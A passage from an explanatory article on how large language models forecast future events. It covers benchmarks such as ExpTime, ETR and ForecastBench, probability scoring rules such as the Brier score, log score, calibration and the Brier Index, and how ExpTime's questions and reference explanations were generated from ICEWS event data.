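# Forecasting future events with large language models, and the benchmarks that also ask for an explanation

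## What it means to forecast an event from a document

Forecasting with a large language model means asking the model about a future event and getting back a probability that the event will happen, often with written reasons. The model may answer from what it already knows, or it may search the news first. In document-based forecasting, it receives a short text about past events and answers from that text without searching further. In *Back to the Future*, Yuan and Huang (2023) introduced what they describe as the first task of this kind that also asks for an explanation, along with a benchmark (a set of test questions and a scoring method) called ExpTime. A second benchmark for forecasting with explanations, ETR, followed in 2025.

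### What a language model has read

A large language model is a program that continues text. Developers train it on a very large collection of writing to predict the next word or piece of a word, then tune it on instructions and on people's preferences among answers. Training adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that store what it learns. After release, these numbers stay fixed until the developer trains a new version, so the model's training data contain little or nothing about events after a certain date, called its knowledge cutoff.

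A model's knowledge cutoff is hard to pin down. *LLMLagBench* (Pęzik, Kaczyński and colleagues, 2025) tests a range of models on 1,713 questions about news events from 2021 to 2025 and looks for the dates at which the quality of their answers drops. For OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, the drop came in September 2023, although OpenAI had declared a cutoff of July 2024 and the model, when asked, gave September 2021. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 had two drops, in February 2023 and December 2024, with patchy knowledge in between. Some of that patchiness may be due to refusals, since the model declined to answer nearly half of the questions from that period. *Dated Data* (2024) traces similar mismatches to two problems with the training text. Copies of the web contain older material than their dates suggest, and developers have trouble removing duplicates.

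A forecasting test depends on this date. If the event happened before the cutoff, a model can get the answer right by remembering it.

Many models also write out their reasoning step by step before they answer, in text called the chain of thought. *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility* (2024) states that this improves performance on complex tasks, and cites evidence that users may rely on the chain of thought too much, even when it is wrong.

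### The parts of a forecast question

A forecast question needs an event, a date and a rule that settles the answer. One example in *Benchmarking Forecasting Agents on Yesterday's Tomorrows* (Wang, Wang and Deng, 2026) is whether the Seattle Seahawks will beat the New England Patriots in the opening game of the American football season on September 9, 2026. Under the question's rule, the league's official final score decides the answer, and a tie counts as No. If the teams don't complete the game that day, the question stays open.

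This care also helps with questions that look simpler. Another question in the same set asks, as of July 1, 2026, whether the first estimate of British economic growth for the second quarter will exceed 0.6%. The quarter had ended by then, but the question was still a forecast because the Office for National Statistics would not publish its estimate until August 13.

The forecaster replies with a probability between 0 and 1. Somebody then resolves the question by checking the outcome against the rule. Wang and colleagues also asked whether Disney's live-action *Moana* would take more than $56.6 million on its opening weekend. The models gave probabilities between 0.72 and 0.99. The film took $43.1 million, so the question resolved No.

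### The task as ExpTime defines it

In Yuan and Huang's definition of the combined task, a model is given a document *D*, which describes events that took place between times *t₁* and *t₂*, and a query about one event at a later time *t₃*. The model must use the document to produce *P*, the probability of the query event given the events in *D*, and *F*, an explanation of its reasoning.

An invented case makes this easier to hold. Suppose *D* is the following text about a port that doesn't exist:

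> On March 3 the dockworkers' union at the port of Arvenna turned down a 3 percent pay offer. On March 7, 88 percent of its members voted to authorize a strike. On March 10 the port authority asked the state mediator to step in. On March 12 the two sides met for six hours and agreed to meet again on March 17.

Here *t₁* is March 3 and *t₂* is March 12. The question is whether the dockworkers will be on strike on March 20 (*t₃*). The answer is Yes if the port authority's bulletin for that day records a full shift lost to a strike. A model might answer *P* = 0.3 and give this as *F*: "The vote was lopsided, so a strike is a real possibility. But both sides have gone to a mediator and set a date for more talks, and unions often hold a strike vote to strengthen their bargaining position. A walkout three days after the next meeting seems early."

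The remark about what unions often do is not in *D*. It comes from the model's training, and it is a loose appeal to a base rate, meaning how often events of a given kind happen. So although the definition conditions *P* on the document's events, a model that answers such a question also draws on what it learned in training, and that knowledge cannot be cleanly excluded.

ExpTime's own questions are coarser than its definition. A sample question asks whether China will host a visit by Barack Obama on a given day in November 2014, and tells the model to answer yes, no or unsure first and then explain. "Unsure" is the right reply when the document has no bearing on the question. The model never has to state a number. A language model writes from beginning to end, so reasons that come after the answer can't have helped to produce it. Such reasons are not a chain of thought, though they may still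 accurately describe how the model reached its answer.

### Three tasks that look similar

The Arvenna text also supports questions that require no forecasting. "What share of the members voted for a strike?" is reading comprehension, because the answer, 88 percent, is in the text. Jin, Khanna and colleagues (2020) built an early forecasting benchmark, *ForecastQA*, around this contrast. They had workers write questions from 2019 news articles, hid those articles, and let the model use only articles published before each question's cutoff date. Three annotators then checked that earlier articles allowed an educated guess but didn't settle the answer, which removed 31% of the questions. For example, one question asks which country will drop Japan as a trading partner in August 2019. The available article, from January, describes the anger between Japan and South Korea but doesn't mention a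 break in trade, so the reader has to infer the break from the anger.

The question "Did the vote come before the request for a mediator?" is about temporal order, which Yuan and Huang treat as a step before forecasting. A system first finds expressions such as "yesterday" and turns them into dates, then puts the events in order, and only then predicts what will happen next.

The third related task is forecasting a numerical series. Given a year of daily container counts from Arvenna, a statistical model could predict later counts without using any text. Many important questions have no such series to extend, such as whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon offensively in the next ten years, an example from *ForecastBench* (Karger, Bastani and colleagues, 2025). The two tasks overlap, though, because *ForecastBench* also turns series into forecast questions, such as whether the number of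 protests in Niger will rise by at least 10%.

### What the forecaster may consult, and when

Researchers run these tests in three main settings. The model may see only the question, receive a document with it, or search freely. Some tests limit the search to a closed archive.

What a forecasting score measures depends on whether the model can search. Wang and colleagues gave 287 questions to eight models with and without search, and reported accuracy on an index where a constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50 and a perfect forecaster scores 100. The models scored between 50.3 and 55.0 with only the question, and between 51.8 and 58.4 with an archive and screened web search. A model's gain from search was only weakly related to its accuracy without search, but strongly related to how many pages it read. Claude Opus 5.5 was the most accurate without tools, but it read less than one page per question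 and gained only 2.4 points. Eight models is a small sample for a correlation, but diligence in searching does seem to be a separate skill from judgment.

Document-based forecasting gives every model the same text, so the results don't depend on how well a model searches for information. That is its appeal, but it also leaves out a good part of a forecaster's job, because whoever chose the events for the document has already decided what is relevant.

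The other choice is timing. A live test asks about events whose outcome nobody knows yet. For ForecastBench, a live test, Karger and colleagues release 1,000 questions every two weeks, drawn from nine sources. Several of the sources are prediction markets or similar platforms. On a prediction market, people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, so a contract's price serves as the crowd's estimate of the event's probability. For comparison, Karger and colleagues also collect forecasts from superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in forecasting tournaments.

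A retrospective test asks about events that have already resolved as if they had not, so results are available immediately. The risk is leakage, where information about the outcome reaches the forecaster before it answers. Karger and colleagues point out that the training cutoff dates developers report may be inaccurate and that later stages of training can add newer knowledge. Live tests avoid leakage by asking about events that have not yet resolved, but the organizers have to wait for the outcomes, up to ten years for ForecastBench's longest questions. Scores from different months are also hard to compare because the questions differ.

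Wang and colleagues ran a retrospective test with a recent date. They posed every question as of July 1, 2026, after the stated cutoffs of GPT-6 Astra (April 2026) and Claude Opus 5.5 (June 2026). Several other developers state no cutoff, and the dates for most of their models are estimates. ExpTime is a much weaker retrospective test because its events date from 2005 to 2018, before the release of every model that Yuan and Huang tested.

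### What a probability means for an event that happens once

The dockworkers of Arvenna will either be on strike on March 20 or they won't, and the day won't repeat, so it's fair to ask what a forecast of 0.3 could mean.

Arbital's *Probability interpretations*, a page on a website of mathematical explanations, discusses the same puzzle using Hillary Clinton's chances, as of June 2016, of winning that year's US presidential election. On the propensity view, Clinton has some real, physical chance of winning. A market price that moves from 60% to 80% in a week is then a poor guide to that chance, which surely doesn't change so fast. On the frequentist view, a probability is a rate over repeated trials, so nothing rigorous can be said about one election. On the subjective view, the uncertainty is in the forecaster's mind. Arbital's *Interpretations of "probability"* describes a probability of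 50% as a readiness to bet at even odds.

In practice, forecasting tests rely on the subjective view of probability. Under their usual measure, the Brier score, a forecaster gets the best expected score by reporting the probability it believes. The statistician David Spiegelhalter, quoted in *Why probability probably doesn't exist* (2025), holds that any numerical probability is constructed from judgments and often doubtful assumptions, and that in most circumstances it doesn't estimate a true underlying quantity. If he is right, the 0.3 for Arvenna can be checked only against the outcome, because there is no correct probability to compare it with.

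A single outcome is very weak evidence about the quality of a forecast. If the strike goes ahead, a forecast of 0.3 may still have been right, since events with that probability happen about three times in ten. Only a forecast of exactly 0 or 1 can be proved wrong by a single question. Many questions together give stronger evidence. Suppose a forecaster gives a probability of 0.7 to each of ten unrelated events. If that probability is right, about seven should happen, give or take one or two, so five would be no great surprise. With a hundred unrelated events, the expected count is 70, give or take about five, and a count of 50 would be very strong evidence that 0.7 was wrong. The events have to be unrelated because a hundred forecasts about companies in the same stock market crash are closer to one forecast than to a hundred.

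### Correct, calibrated, plausible, faithful

If March 20 passes without a strike at Arvenna, the forecast of 0.3 was correct in the ordinary sense that it favored the right answer. A forecast of 0.02 or a coin flip that landed on No would also be correct in this sense.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. It is a property of a set of forecasts, and a forecaster can be well calibrated while knowing very little about any single case. Of the 287 questions that Wang and colleagues posed, 178 resolved Yes, so someone who answered 0.62 to every question would have been almost perfectly calibrated but given no information about which events would happen. Models with similar accuracy can also differ in calibration. Claude Opus 5.5 came within one point of GPT-6 Astra on the accuracy index, but the average gap between its stated probabilities and the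 observed frequencies was nearly twice as large (0.110 against 0.058).

The other two terms describe the explanation. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define plausibility as how convincing an explanation is to people, and faithfulness as how accurately it reflects the reasoning that led to the model's output. The three sentences about Arvenna are plausible, but reading them more closely won't show whether they are faithful. The model may have reached 0.3 by weighing the vote against the mediation, or it may answer 0.3 whenever a text mentions talks and compose the reasons afterwards. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that human judges can't determine which happened, because they see only how good the explanation looks. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still treats measuring faithfulness as an open problem, since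 researchers can't observe the decision process directly and have to use indirect tests.

Jacovi and Goldberg illustrate the harm with a forecast of whether a defendant will reoffend. A judge reads a model's prediction and the reasons given for it, and assumes the model used those reasons. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case here, because the judge's decision has legal consequences and is based on reasoning the model may never have carried out.

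## How probability forecasts are scored

Once a set of questions has resolved, each question has a forecast between 0 and 1 and an outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A scoring rule turns each forecast and its outcome into a penalty or a reward, and the forecaster's score is the average over all the questions.

Suppose two forecasters assign probabilities to ten events, three of which happen. Forecaster A knows only that about three in ten events of this kind happen, and gives each event a probability of 0.3. Forecaster B studies each case and gives five of the events a probability of 0.8 and the other five 0.1. All three events that happen are among the five to which B gave 0.8.

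### The Brier score and the log score

The Brier score is the mean squared difference between the forecast and the outcome. Lower is better, with 0 for a perfect forecaster and 1 for one that is always certain and always wrong. A forecast of 0.8 scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and 0.8² = 0.64 if it doesn't.

A's penalty is 0.49 for each of the three events that happen and 0.09 for each of the other seven, an average of 0.21. B's penalty is 0.04 for each of three events, 0.64 for each of two and 0.01 for each of five, an average of 0.145. B has the better score, even though almost nine tenths of its total penalty comes from the two events that it gave a probability of 0.8 and that did not happen.

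The log score uses the logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Written as a penalty (minus the natural logarithm, so that lower is again better), it averages 0.611 for A and 0.442 for B. The log and Brier scores usually rank forecasters the same way, but the log score penalizes near-certain forecasts that turn out wrong much more heavily. Murphy (2026), in *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs*, describes a version from the forecasting site Metaculus, on which a forecast of 0.5 earns 0 points and a correct forecast of 1 earns 100. If an event fails to happen, a forecast of 0.99 gets −564 and a forecast of 0.999 gets −897. The Brier scores for the same two forecasts are nearly equal, at 0.980 and 0.998. A forecast of exactly 0 for an event that happens gets a Brier score of 1 and an infinite log penalty.

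### Proper scoring rules

Suppose a forecaster believes that the dockworkers of Arvenna will be on strike on March 20 with probability *q*, and reports *p*. With probability *q* the strike happens and the report costs (1 − *p*)². Otherwise it costs *p*². The expected Brier score is

*q*(1 − *p*)² + (1 − *q*)*p*² = (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*)

Multiplying out the left side gives *p*² − 2*pq* + *q*, and adding and subtracting *q*² gives the right side. The term *q*(1 − *q*) doesn't depend on the report. The term (*p* − *q*)² is the expected penalty for reporting something other than the forecaster's real belief. It is zero when the forecaster reports that belief and positive otherwise, so reporting it gives the best expected score. A scoring rule with this property is called proper, and *Foresight Arena* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026) uses this short proof to show that the Brier score is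 proper. The proof doesn't need a true physical chance of a strike, because *q* can be what the forecaster believes.

The squared term also keeps the penalty for small errors low. A forecaster whose estimate is 0.3 has an expected score of 0.21 if it reports 0.3, 0.22 if it reports 0.4 and 0.30 if it reports 0.

Absolute error, the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, is not a proper score, although it may look like a more natural measure than squared error. If a forecaster believes the probability of a strike is 0.3 and reports *p*, its expected absolute error is 0.3 + 0.4*p*. Reporting 0.3 gives an expected error of 0.42, while reporting 0 gives the minimum, 0.30. Kučinskas, Bastani and Reynolds show in *Making Forecasting Scores Easier to Interpret* that, under absolute error, a forecaster should always report 0 when it believes the probability is below one half and 1 when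 it believes the probability is above one half. Training a model on absolute error would therefore train it to overstate its confidence.

The log score is also proper, because its expected penalty, −*q* ln *p* − (1 − *q*) ln(1 − *p*), is lowest at *p* = *q*. Trading profit, which some benchmarks use, isn't proper. Nechepurenko and Shuvalov point out that profit also depends on the size and timing of the bets, so a forecaster with accurate probabilities can still lose money.

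### Measuring calibration and discrimination separately

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Wang and colleagues use a version that groups forecasts into ten bins of equal width (0 to 0.1, 0.1 to 0.2 and so on). Each bin has a gap between its average forecast and the share of its events that happened. The ECE is the average of these gaps, weighted by the number of forecasts in each bin.

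Although A never looked at the individual cases, its ECE is a perfect 0, because all its forecasts fall in one bin, where the average forecast is 0.3 and three in ten events happened. B forecast 0.8 for half of the events, of which 60% happened, and 0.1 for the other half, none of which happened. The gaps are 0.2 and 0.1, so B's ECE is their average, 0.15.

Another weakness of ECE is that chance alone pushes it above zero. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster spread 287 forecasts evenly over ten bins, each bin would hold about 29, and random variation in the outcomes would produce an average ECE of about 0.06. GPT-6 Astra's ECE of 0.058 on Wang and colleagues' 287 questions is therefore no clear sign of miscalibration.

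Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to events that don't. A common measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It is the probability that a randomly chosen event that happened got a higher forecast than a randomly chosen event that didn't, with ties counting as half. A value of 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means none.

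In the example there are 3 × 7 = 21 such pairs. All of A's are ties, so A scores 0.5. B ranks 15 pairs correctly and ties on 6, so it scores (15 + 6/2)/21, or 0.86. AUROC uses only the order of the forecasts, so B would still score 0.86 if it divided every probability by ten, even though those forecasts would be badly wrong as probabilities.

### Splitting the Brier score into parts

According to *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, the Brier score owes much of its popularity to the fact that it splits into simple expressions for calibration and discrimination. The split, which comes from meteorology, is

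Brier score = uncertainty + reliability − resolution

- **Uncertainty** is *o*(1 − *o*), where *o* is the share of all events that happened. It depends only on the questions.
- **Reliability** is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the observed frequency in each group of forecasts. Despite its name, it is an error, and lower is better.
- **Resolution** is the average squared gap between the observed frequency in each group and the overall share *o*. Higher is better. This technical sense has nothing to do with the resolution of a question.

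For B, uncertainty is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The observed frequencies in its two groups are 0.6 and 0, each 0.3 away from the overall 0.3, so resolution is 0.3² = 0.09. Reliability is the average of 0.2² and 0.1², or 0.025. B's score is therefore 0.21 + 0.025 − 0.09 = 0.145, as found earlier. For A, reliability and resolution are both zero, so its score equals the uncertainty.

The split also shows how much B could improve through better calibration alone. If B had forecast 0.6 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.1, the reliability term would be zero and B's score would fall to 0.12.

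| Forecaster | Brier score | Log penalty | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: always 0.3 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0 | 0.50 |
| B: 0.8 or 0.1 | 0.145 | 0.442 | 0.15 | 0.86 |
| B recalibrated: 0.6 or 0 | 0.120 | 0.337 | 0 | 0.86 |

The recalibrated B is only possible in hindsight, since nobody could have chosen 0.6 and 0 without knowing the outcomes. On new questions, its forecasts of 0 would also risk an infinite log penalty. The split is exact when all the forecasts in a group are identical, as B's are, and approximate when they differ.

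### What counts as a good score

Two baselines for the Brier score are not hard to beat. Always forecasting 0.5 gives a score of 0.25 on any set of questions. Drawing probabilities uniformly at random gives about 0.333 on average, which is worse because the score penalizes random confidence more than no confidence.

Always forecasting the base rate is a tougher standard. Its score equals the uncertainty term, *o*(1 − *o*), so it varies with the question set. If half the events happen, it scores 0.25. If one in twenty happens, it scores 0.0475, and a forecaster with a Brier score of 0.06 on those questions would look very accurate despite doing worse than forecasting 5% every time. The comparison is slightly unfair to the forecaster, because the exact base rate is known only after the questions resolve. But it separates knowledge about individual events from what anyone could achieve by knowing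 the base rate.

Li, Li and Cong (*Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, 2026) applied this standard to 3,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a prediction market. They gave six models only the text of each question, without documents, search or market prices. The scores below are for questions that resolved on or after June 30, 2025, about 1,500 for most of the models. Always forecasting the base rate scored 0.216 on these questions, which means the outcomes split roughly 68 to 32.

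| Model | Brier score | Improvement on the base rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 0.183 | 0.033 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.186 | 0.030 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.189 | 0.028 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.192 | 0.024 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 0.210 | 0.006 (within chance) |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.234 | −0.018 |

The four Claude models had only 11% to 15% less error than the base-rate forecast, although a score of 0.183 looks fairly good compared with a constant forecast of 0.5. The larger Qwen model was indistinguishable from the base rate, and the smaller one did worse than a constant forecast. Claude Sonnet 4.6's modest gain may come partly from memory, since 480 of the later questions resolved before its training cutoff.

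Li and colleagues also split the scores for Opus, and the result shows how a raw score can mislead. Opus's score improved from 0.207 on questions that resolved by the end of 2024 to 0.193 on later ones, but it would have become slightly worse if the questions' uncertainty had not fallen from 0.233 to 0.215. Opus was worse at telling the later events apart, with resolution falling from 0.048 to 0.034, and its calibration improved by slightly less than resolution fell.

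Li and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't compare the models with the market price or with expert forecasters, so it's unclear how much better anyone could have done on these questions. Even a forecaster that knew the right probability *q* for every question would have an expected score of *q*(1 − *q*) on each, so zero isn't a realistic target.

The models in that study were no longer the newest by autumn 2026, but Wang and colleagues tested newer ones and got broadly similar results. On their 287 questions, forecasting the base rate of 0.62 every time would have scored about 0.236. Without search, the best model scored about 0.20, which reduces that error by about 14%, and the weakest scored worse than that constant forecast would have. With search, the best model reduced the error by about 27%.

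### The Brier Index

Squared probabilities mean little to most readers, which is why Kučinskas and colleagues proposed the Brier Index:

Brier Index = (1 − √Brier score) × 100%

Wang and colleagues reported their results on this accuracy index. A constant forecast of 0.5 scores 50, perfect foresight scores 100, and complete certainty in the wrong answer every time scores 0. In the example, A scores 54.2, B 61.9 and the recalibrated B 65.4.

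Superforecasters had a Brier Index of 70.6 on ForecastBench when the index appeared. A forecaster would get the same score by giving 70.6% to every event that happens and 29.4% to every event that doesn't. The score doesn't mean that 70.6% of the forecasts were right, because someone who gives 51% to every event that happens and 49% to every event that doesn't is on the right side of 50% every time, yet has an index of 51.

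Because of the square root, the index is not strictly proper. Kučinskas and colleagues first claimed that it was, but withdrew the claim on March 5, 2026, after two readers spotted the mistake. On a single question, the index is absolute error reversed so that higher is better, and it gives forecasters the same incentive to claim certainty. The distortion shrinks quickly as the number of questions grows. In their example with ten independent questions, each with a true probability of 70%, the best report is already very close to 70%.

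Taking the square root also makes the same improvement in Brier score worth more index points when the score is already good. Going from 0.25 to 0.24 adds 1.0 points, while going from 0.09 to 0.08 adds 1.7. When Kučinskas and colleagues switched measures, their straight-line projection of when language models would catch up with superforecasters moved from March to May 2027, though the forecasts themselves hadn't changed. The switch didn't change ForecastBench's ranking, because ForecastBench takes the root after averaging over all questions, which keeps forecasters in the same order. Murphy adds that the order can change if someone computes separate indexes for market questions and the rest, then averages the two.

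### When forecasters answer different questions

In Murphy's analysis of ForecastBench questions, difficulty explains 62% of the variance in performance, so a forecaster can lead a ranking because its questions were easier.

The cleanest way to compare forecasters is to score them on the same questions and average the question-by-question differences. In Li and colleagues' results, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 0.183 (95% confidence interval 0.173 to 0.193) and Opus 4.6 scored 0.192 (0.181 to 0.203). These intervals overlap so much that the two models look equal. But on the 1,501 questions that both answered, Opus 4.6 was worse by 0.009, with an interval of 0.001 to 0.017, which excludes zero. Pairing works here because both models tend to do badly on the same questions, so the shared difficulty cancels out.

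ForecastBench can't rely on pairing forecasts on the same questions, because models released years apart answer different ones. *How well can large language models predict the future?*, by Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger, describes its solution, the difficulty-adjusted Brier score. This score subtracts an estimate of each question's difficulty from the forecaster's penalty, then adds back the average difficulty so that the result can still be read like a Brier score. For questions from prediction markets, the difficulty is the squared error of the market price. Questions generated from data series have no price, so a statistical model uses all forecasters' results to estimate one number for each forecaster's skill and one for each question's difficulty.

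Suppose forecaster X scores 0.06 on questions where the market scored 0.05, and Y scores 0.18 on questions where the market scored 0.20. X has the better raw score, but Y ranks higher after adjustment because Y did 0.02 better than the market and X did 0.01 worse. *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), an independent analysis posted on a forum, reports a simulation by ForecastBench's makers in which the adjusted scores had a rank correlation of 0.91 with the forecasters' true order, against 0.64 for raw scores.

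On market questions, the adjusted score measures skill relative to the market price. A forecaster who copies the latest price has an adjusted penalty of exactly zero before the average is added back. Models and people on ForecastBench saw a price ten days older, and Dominus calculates that repeating that older price would have earned an index of 70.93 in August 2026. For market questions, 70.93 is therefore a far more demanding baseline than 50.

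The average that the adjustment adds back changes as new questions resolve, so indexes published on different dates aren't comparable. Dominus found that the superforecasters' index on market questions fell from 80.3 in April 2026 to 75.6 in August. Their forecasts dated from July 2024 and hadn't changed, but the pool of questions had become harder for the market.

The Forecasting Research Institute, which runs ForecastBench, states in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that its first superforecasters and the latest models had no questions in common. Good Judgment, which sells superforecasting services and so has an interest in the answer, objects in *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* that such a comparison is an extrapolation. The objection is valid, and Bastani and colleagues themselves say that confidence in the ranking falls as forecasters share fewer questions.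 The method also assumes that a forecaster's edge over the market is about the same on hard questions as on easy ones, but Dominus found that when the market's error rises by 0.10, the average forecaster's rises by only about 0.07. That favors whoever gets the harder questions, though by his estimate the effect on the superforecasters' score was tiny.

### How many questions it takes

Ten questions are too few to tell whether A or B is the better forecaster. If one of the three events hadn't happened, A's Brier score would have improved from 0.21 to 0.17 and B's would have worsened from 0.145 to 0.205, putting A ahead.

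Nechepurenko and Shuvalov calculated how many questions are needed to compare forecasters reliably. If two forecasters give *b* and *p* for an event with true probability *q*, the difference between their penalties has a variance of 4*q*(1 − *q*)(*b* − *p*)². When the event has a 50% chance and the forecasts are 0.15 apart, the difference has a standard deviation of 0.15 on each question. Good forecasters' average scores usually differ by far less than that. An 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of 0.02 over the market, at the 5% significance level, takes about 350 questions. An advantage of 0.01 takes about 1,400, and one of 0.005 takes more than 5,500. These counts assume unrelated events. Real question sets often contain several questions about the same election or market, so they need more.

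This limit affected *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (Nechepurenko and Shuvalov, 2026), which compared five ways of organizing several copies of Claude Opus 4.6 into a forecasting team on 100 Polymarket questions. No difference between any two arrangements remained significant after correction for the number of comparisons.

The same arithmetic applies to the top of Wang and colleagues' table, where five models scored between 57 and 58 on the Brier Index. A one-point gap at that level is about 0.008 on the Brier scale. If two models' forecasts typically differ by 0.15, confirming such a gap would take around 2,000 questions. The benchmark has 287, so the order of those five models is very weak evidence of which forecasts better.

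### What labels discard

Some benchmarks, including ExpTime, ask for a label instead of a probability, usually yes, no or unsure. The standard scores for labels are precision, recall and F1. For the label "yes", precision is the share of yes answers that were right, and recall is the share of events that happened for which the forecaster said yes. F1 combines them as 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall), which is high only when both are high.

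If A and B had to turn their probabilities into yes-or-no labels, B would say yes to five events and no to the other five. Three of its yes answers are right, so its precision is 0.6. It says yes to all three events that happened, so its recall is 1, and its F1 is 0.75. A would say no to everything and get an F1 of 0 for yes, although it would be right about seven events in ten. F1 is designed to ignore easy correct noes, which is sensible when the events of interest are rare.

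But labels throw away the forecaster's degree of confidence. Li and colleagues use forecasts of 0.55 and 0.95 to make the point. Both become "yes", and any score based on labels treats them alike. The Brier score doesn't:

| Forecast | Label | Brier penalty if the event happens | Brier penalty if it doesn't |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.55 | yes | 0.2025 | 0.3025 |
| 0.95 | yes | 0.0025 | 0.9025 |

Someone deciding whether to reroute a ship away from Arvenna would treat a 55% chance of a strike very differently from a 95% chance, but F1 counts both as a "yes" and doesn't reward a model for distinguishing them. If B replaced every 0.8 with 0.51, its Brier score would be 0.129; if it replaced them with 1, the score would be 0.205. Its F1 would be 0.75 either way. Calibration can't be measured from yes/no labels, because a "yes" doesn't give a probability to compare with how often the event happens.

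The label "unsure" creates a different problem because events resolve only as yes or no. A forecaster that gives probabilities can express ignorance by staying near the base rate, and its forecast can still be scored against the outcome. When a benchmark counts "unsure" as a correct answer, somebody has to decide that the document supports no forecast, and the score measures agreement with that judgment instead of with what happened.

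## How the explainable forecasting benchmarks are built

ExpTime and ETR both started from databases of recorded events. Researchers used software to turn the records into forecast questions, each with a list or paragraph of earlier events to forecast from. A language model then wrote the reference explanations, which each benchmark stores as its model answers. This method produces thousands of questions cheaply, but the labels "yes", "no" and "unsure" depend on how the software made each question, which differs between the two benchmarks.

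### Events as dated facts

A knowledge graph stores facts as a subject, a relation and an object, such as (Paris, capital of, France). The subjects and objects are the graph's entities. In a drawing, the entities are points and the relations are arrows between them. A temporal knowledge graph adds a date to every fact. The events at Arvenna might look like this in one:

| Subject | Relation | Object | Date |
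|---|---|---|---|
| Dockworkers' union | reject | Port authority | March 3 |
| Dockworkers' union | threaten to strike | Port authority | March 7 |
| Port authority | ask for mediation | State mediator | March 10 |
| Dockworkers' union | meet | Port authority | March 12 |

The table omits the 3 percent offer, the 88 percent vote and the date of the next meeting because its format has no place for them. A forecaster using the table would know less than one reading the original text.

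Forecasting on such a graph means predicting a fact dated later than the facts supplied. Researchers call this extrapolation, as opposed to interpolation, which fills in facts missing from the past.

All of ExpTime and most of ETR come from ICEWS, the Integrated Crisis Early Warning System, which monitors world events for signs of a coming crisis. Its software processes news reports and records who did what to whom on which day, using a fixed list of relations such as "host a visit", "accuse of war crimes" and "conduct strike or boycott". The entities include named people, countries, and broad groups such as "Citizen (Australia)" and "Business (Iran)". Yuan, Huang and colleagues used three standard extracts, covering 2014, 2018, and 2005–2015, which range in size from about 91,000 to about 469,000 facts.

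In ExpTime, the correct answer is "yes" if ICEWS recorded the event on that date. This is a much looser rule than going by a league's official final score, because the record depends on what the press reported and how the software coded it.

### Finding a path to the event

Yuan and colleagues used two existing forecasting programs for temporal knowledge graphs, TLogic and TimeTraveler, to find earlier facts that could serve as reasons to expect each event. They chose these programs because people can read the chains of facts behind their predictions.

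TLogic learns rules by sampling walks from fact to fact in the graph and looking for patterns that recur, for example that a country often hosts a leader soon after the leader expresses an intent to meet. It then applies these rules to the question. TimeTraveler starts at one entity and moves along the facts to others. It is trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards it for ending at the right entity, and its route serves as the explanation. Yuan and colleagues averaged the two programs' confidence in each prediction and kept the paths with the highest confidence.

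Their main worked example is the visit by Barack Obama to China on November 10, 2014. The path has three steps:

1. Iran signs a formal agreement with Obama on November 6.
2. Obama expresses an intent to meet or negotiate with China on November 4.
3. China hosts a visit by Obama on November 10.

The second step is a good reason to expect the visit. The first has no obvious connection to China and happened after the second. The path links facts that share entities, whether or not one event led to the next.

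### From facts to a document and an explanation

Yuan and colleagues then used ChatGPT to turn the facts into an ordinary text and the path into an explanation. For the Obama question, the procedure ran as follows:

1. **Collect the context.** The software gathers the facts from the week before the event that involve either China or Obama, and adds the facts on the path.
2. **Write the document.** ChatGPT turns these facts into a coherent paragraph with exact dates. This is the document *D* that a tested model receives.
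3. **Fill in a template.** The software puts the path into a fixed pattern of words, which states that the event is plausible, lists the steps as reasons and repeats the prediction.
4. **Check the template.** ChatGPT judges whether the prediction is correct given the reasoning steps, and briefly explains its verdict.
5. **Polish or revise.** If the verdict is "correct", ChatGPT makes the text more readable and expands each step. If it is "wrong", ChatGPT receives the collected facts as well and rewrites the reasoning until it supports the right prediction.

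In the last step, ChatGPT already has the prediction and only has to find reasons that support it, while a tested model also has to make the prediction.

The finished explanation for the Obama question doesn't use the path, leaving out both the Iranian agreement and Obama's stated intent to meet. Its reasoning is instead that China has a pattern of hosting foreign leaders, based on a visit by Michael Sata, then president of Zambia, in January 2014 and one by Obama in March. Under Yuan and colleagues' rule for collecting facts, neither visit belongs in the document, which covers November 4 to 7. A tested model's explanation based on the intent to meet would give a better reason than the reference explanation but share fewer words with it.

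Yuan and colleagues include a second example to show why they didn't just ask ChatGPT the question and store its answer. The document records that Iran hosted Evangelos Venizelos, then the Greek foreign minister, on March 14, 2014, and the question is whether Iran will host him on March 16. Asked directly, ChatGPT treated the question as reading comprehension and replied that this wasn't possible, because the document mentions no visit on March 16. The revised answer predicts that Iran will host him, because it had received a British envoy in January and Venizelos on March 15. But the document dates Venizelos's visit to March 14, so the answer that Yuan and colleagues present as better contains a wrong date.

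### Making questions with the answers "no" and "unsure"

Every event in the graph gives a question whose answer is yes. A model trained only on these questions would learn to always answer yes, so Yuan and colleagues made two other kinds of question by altering recorded facts.

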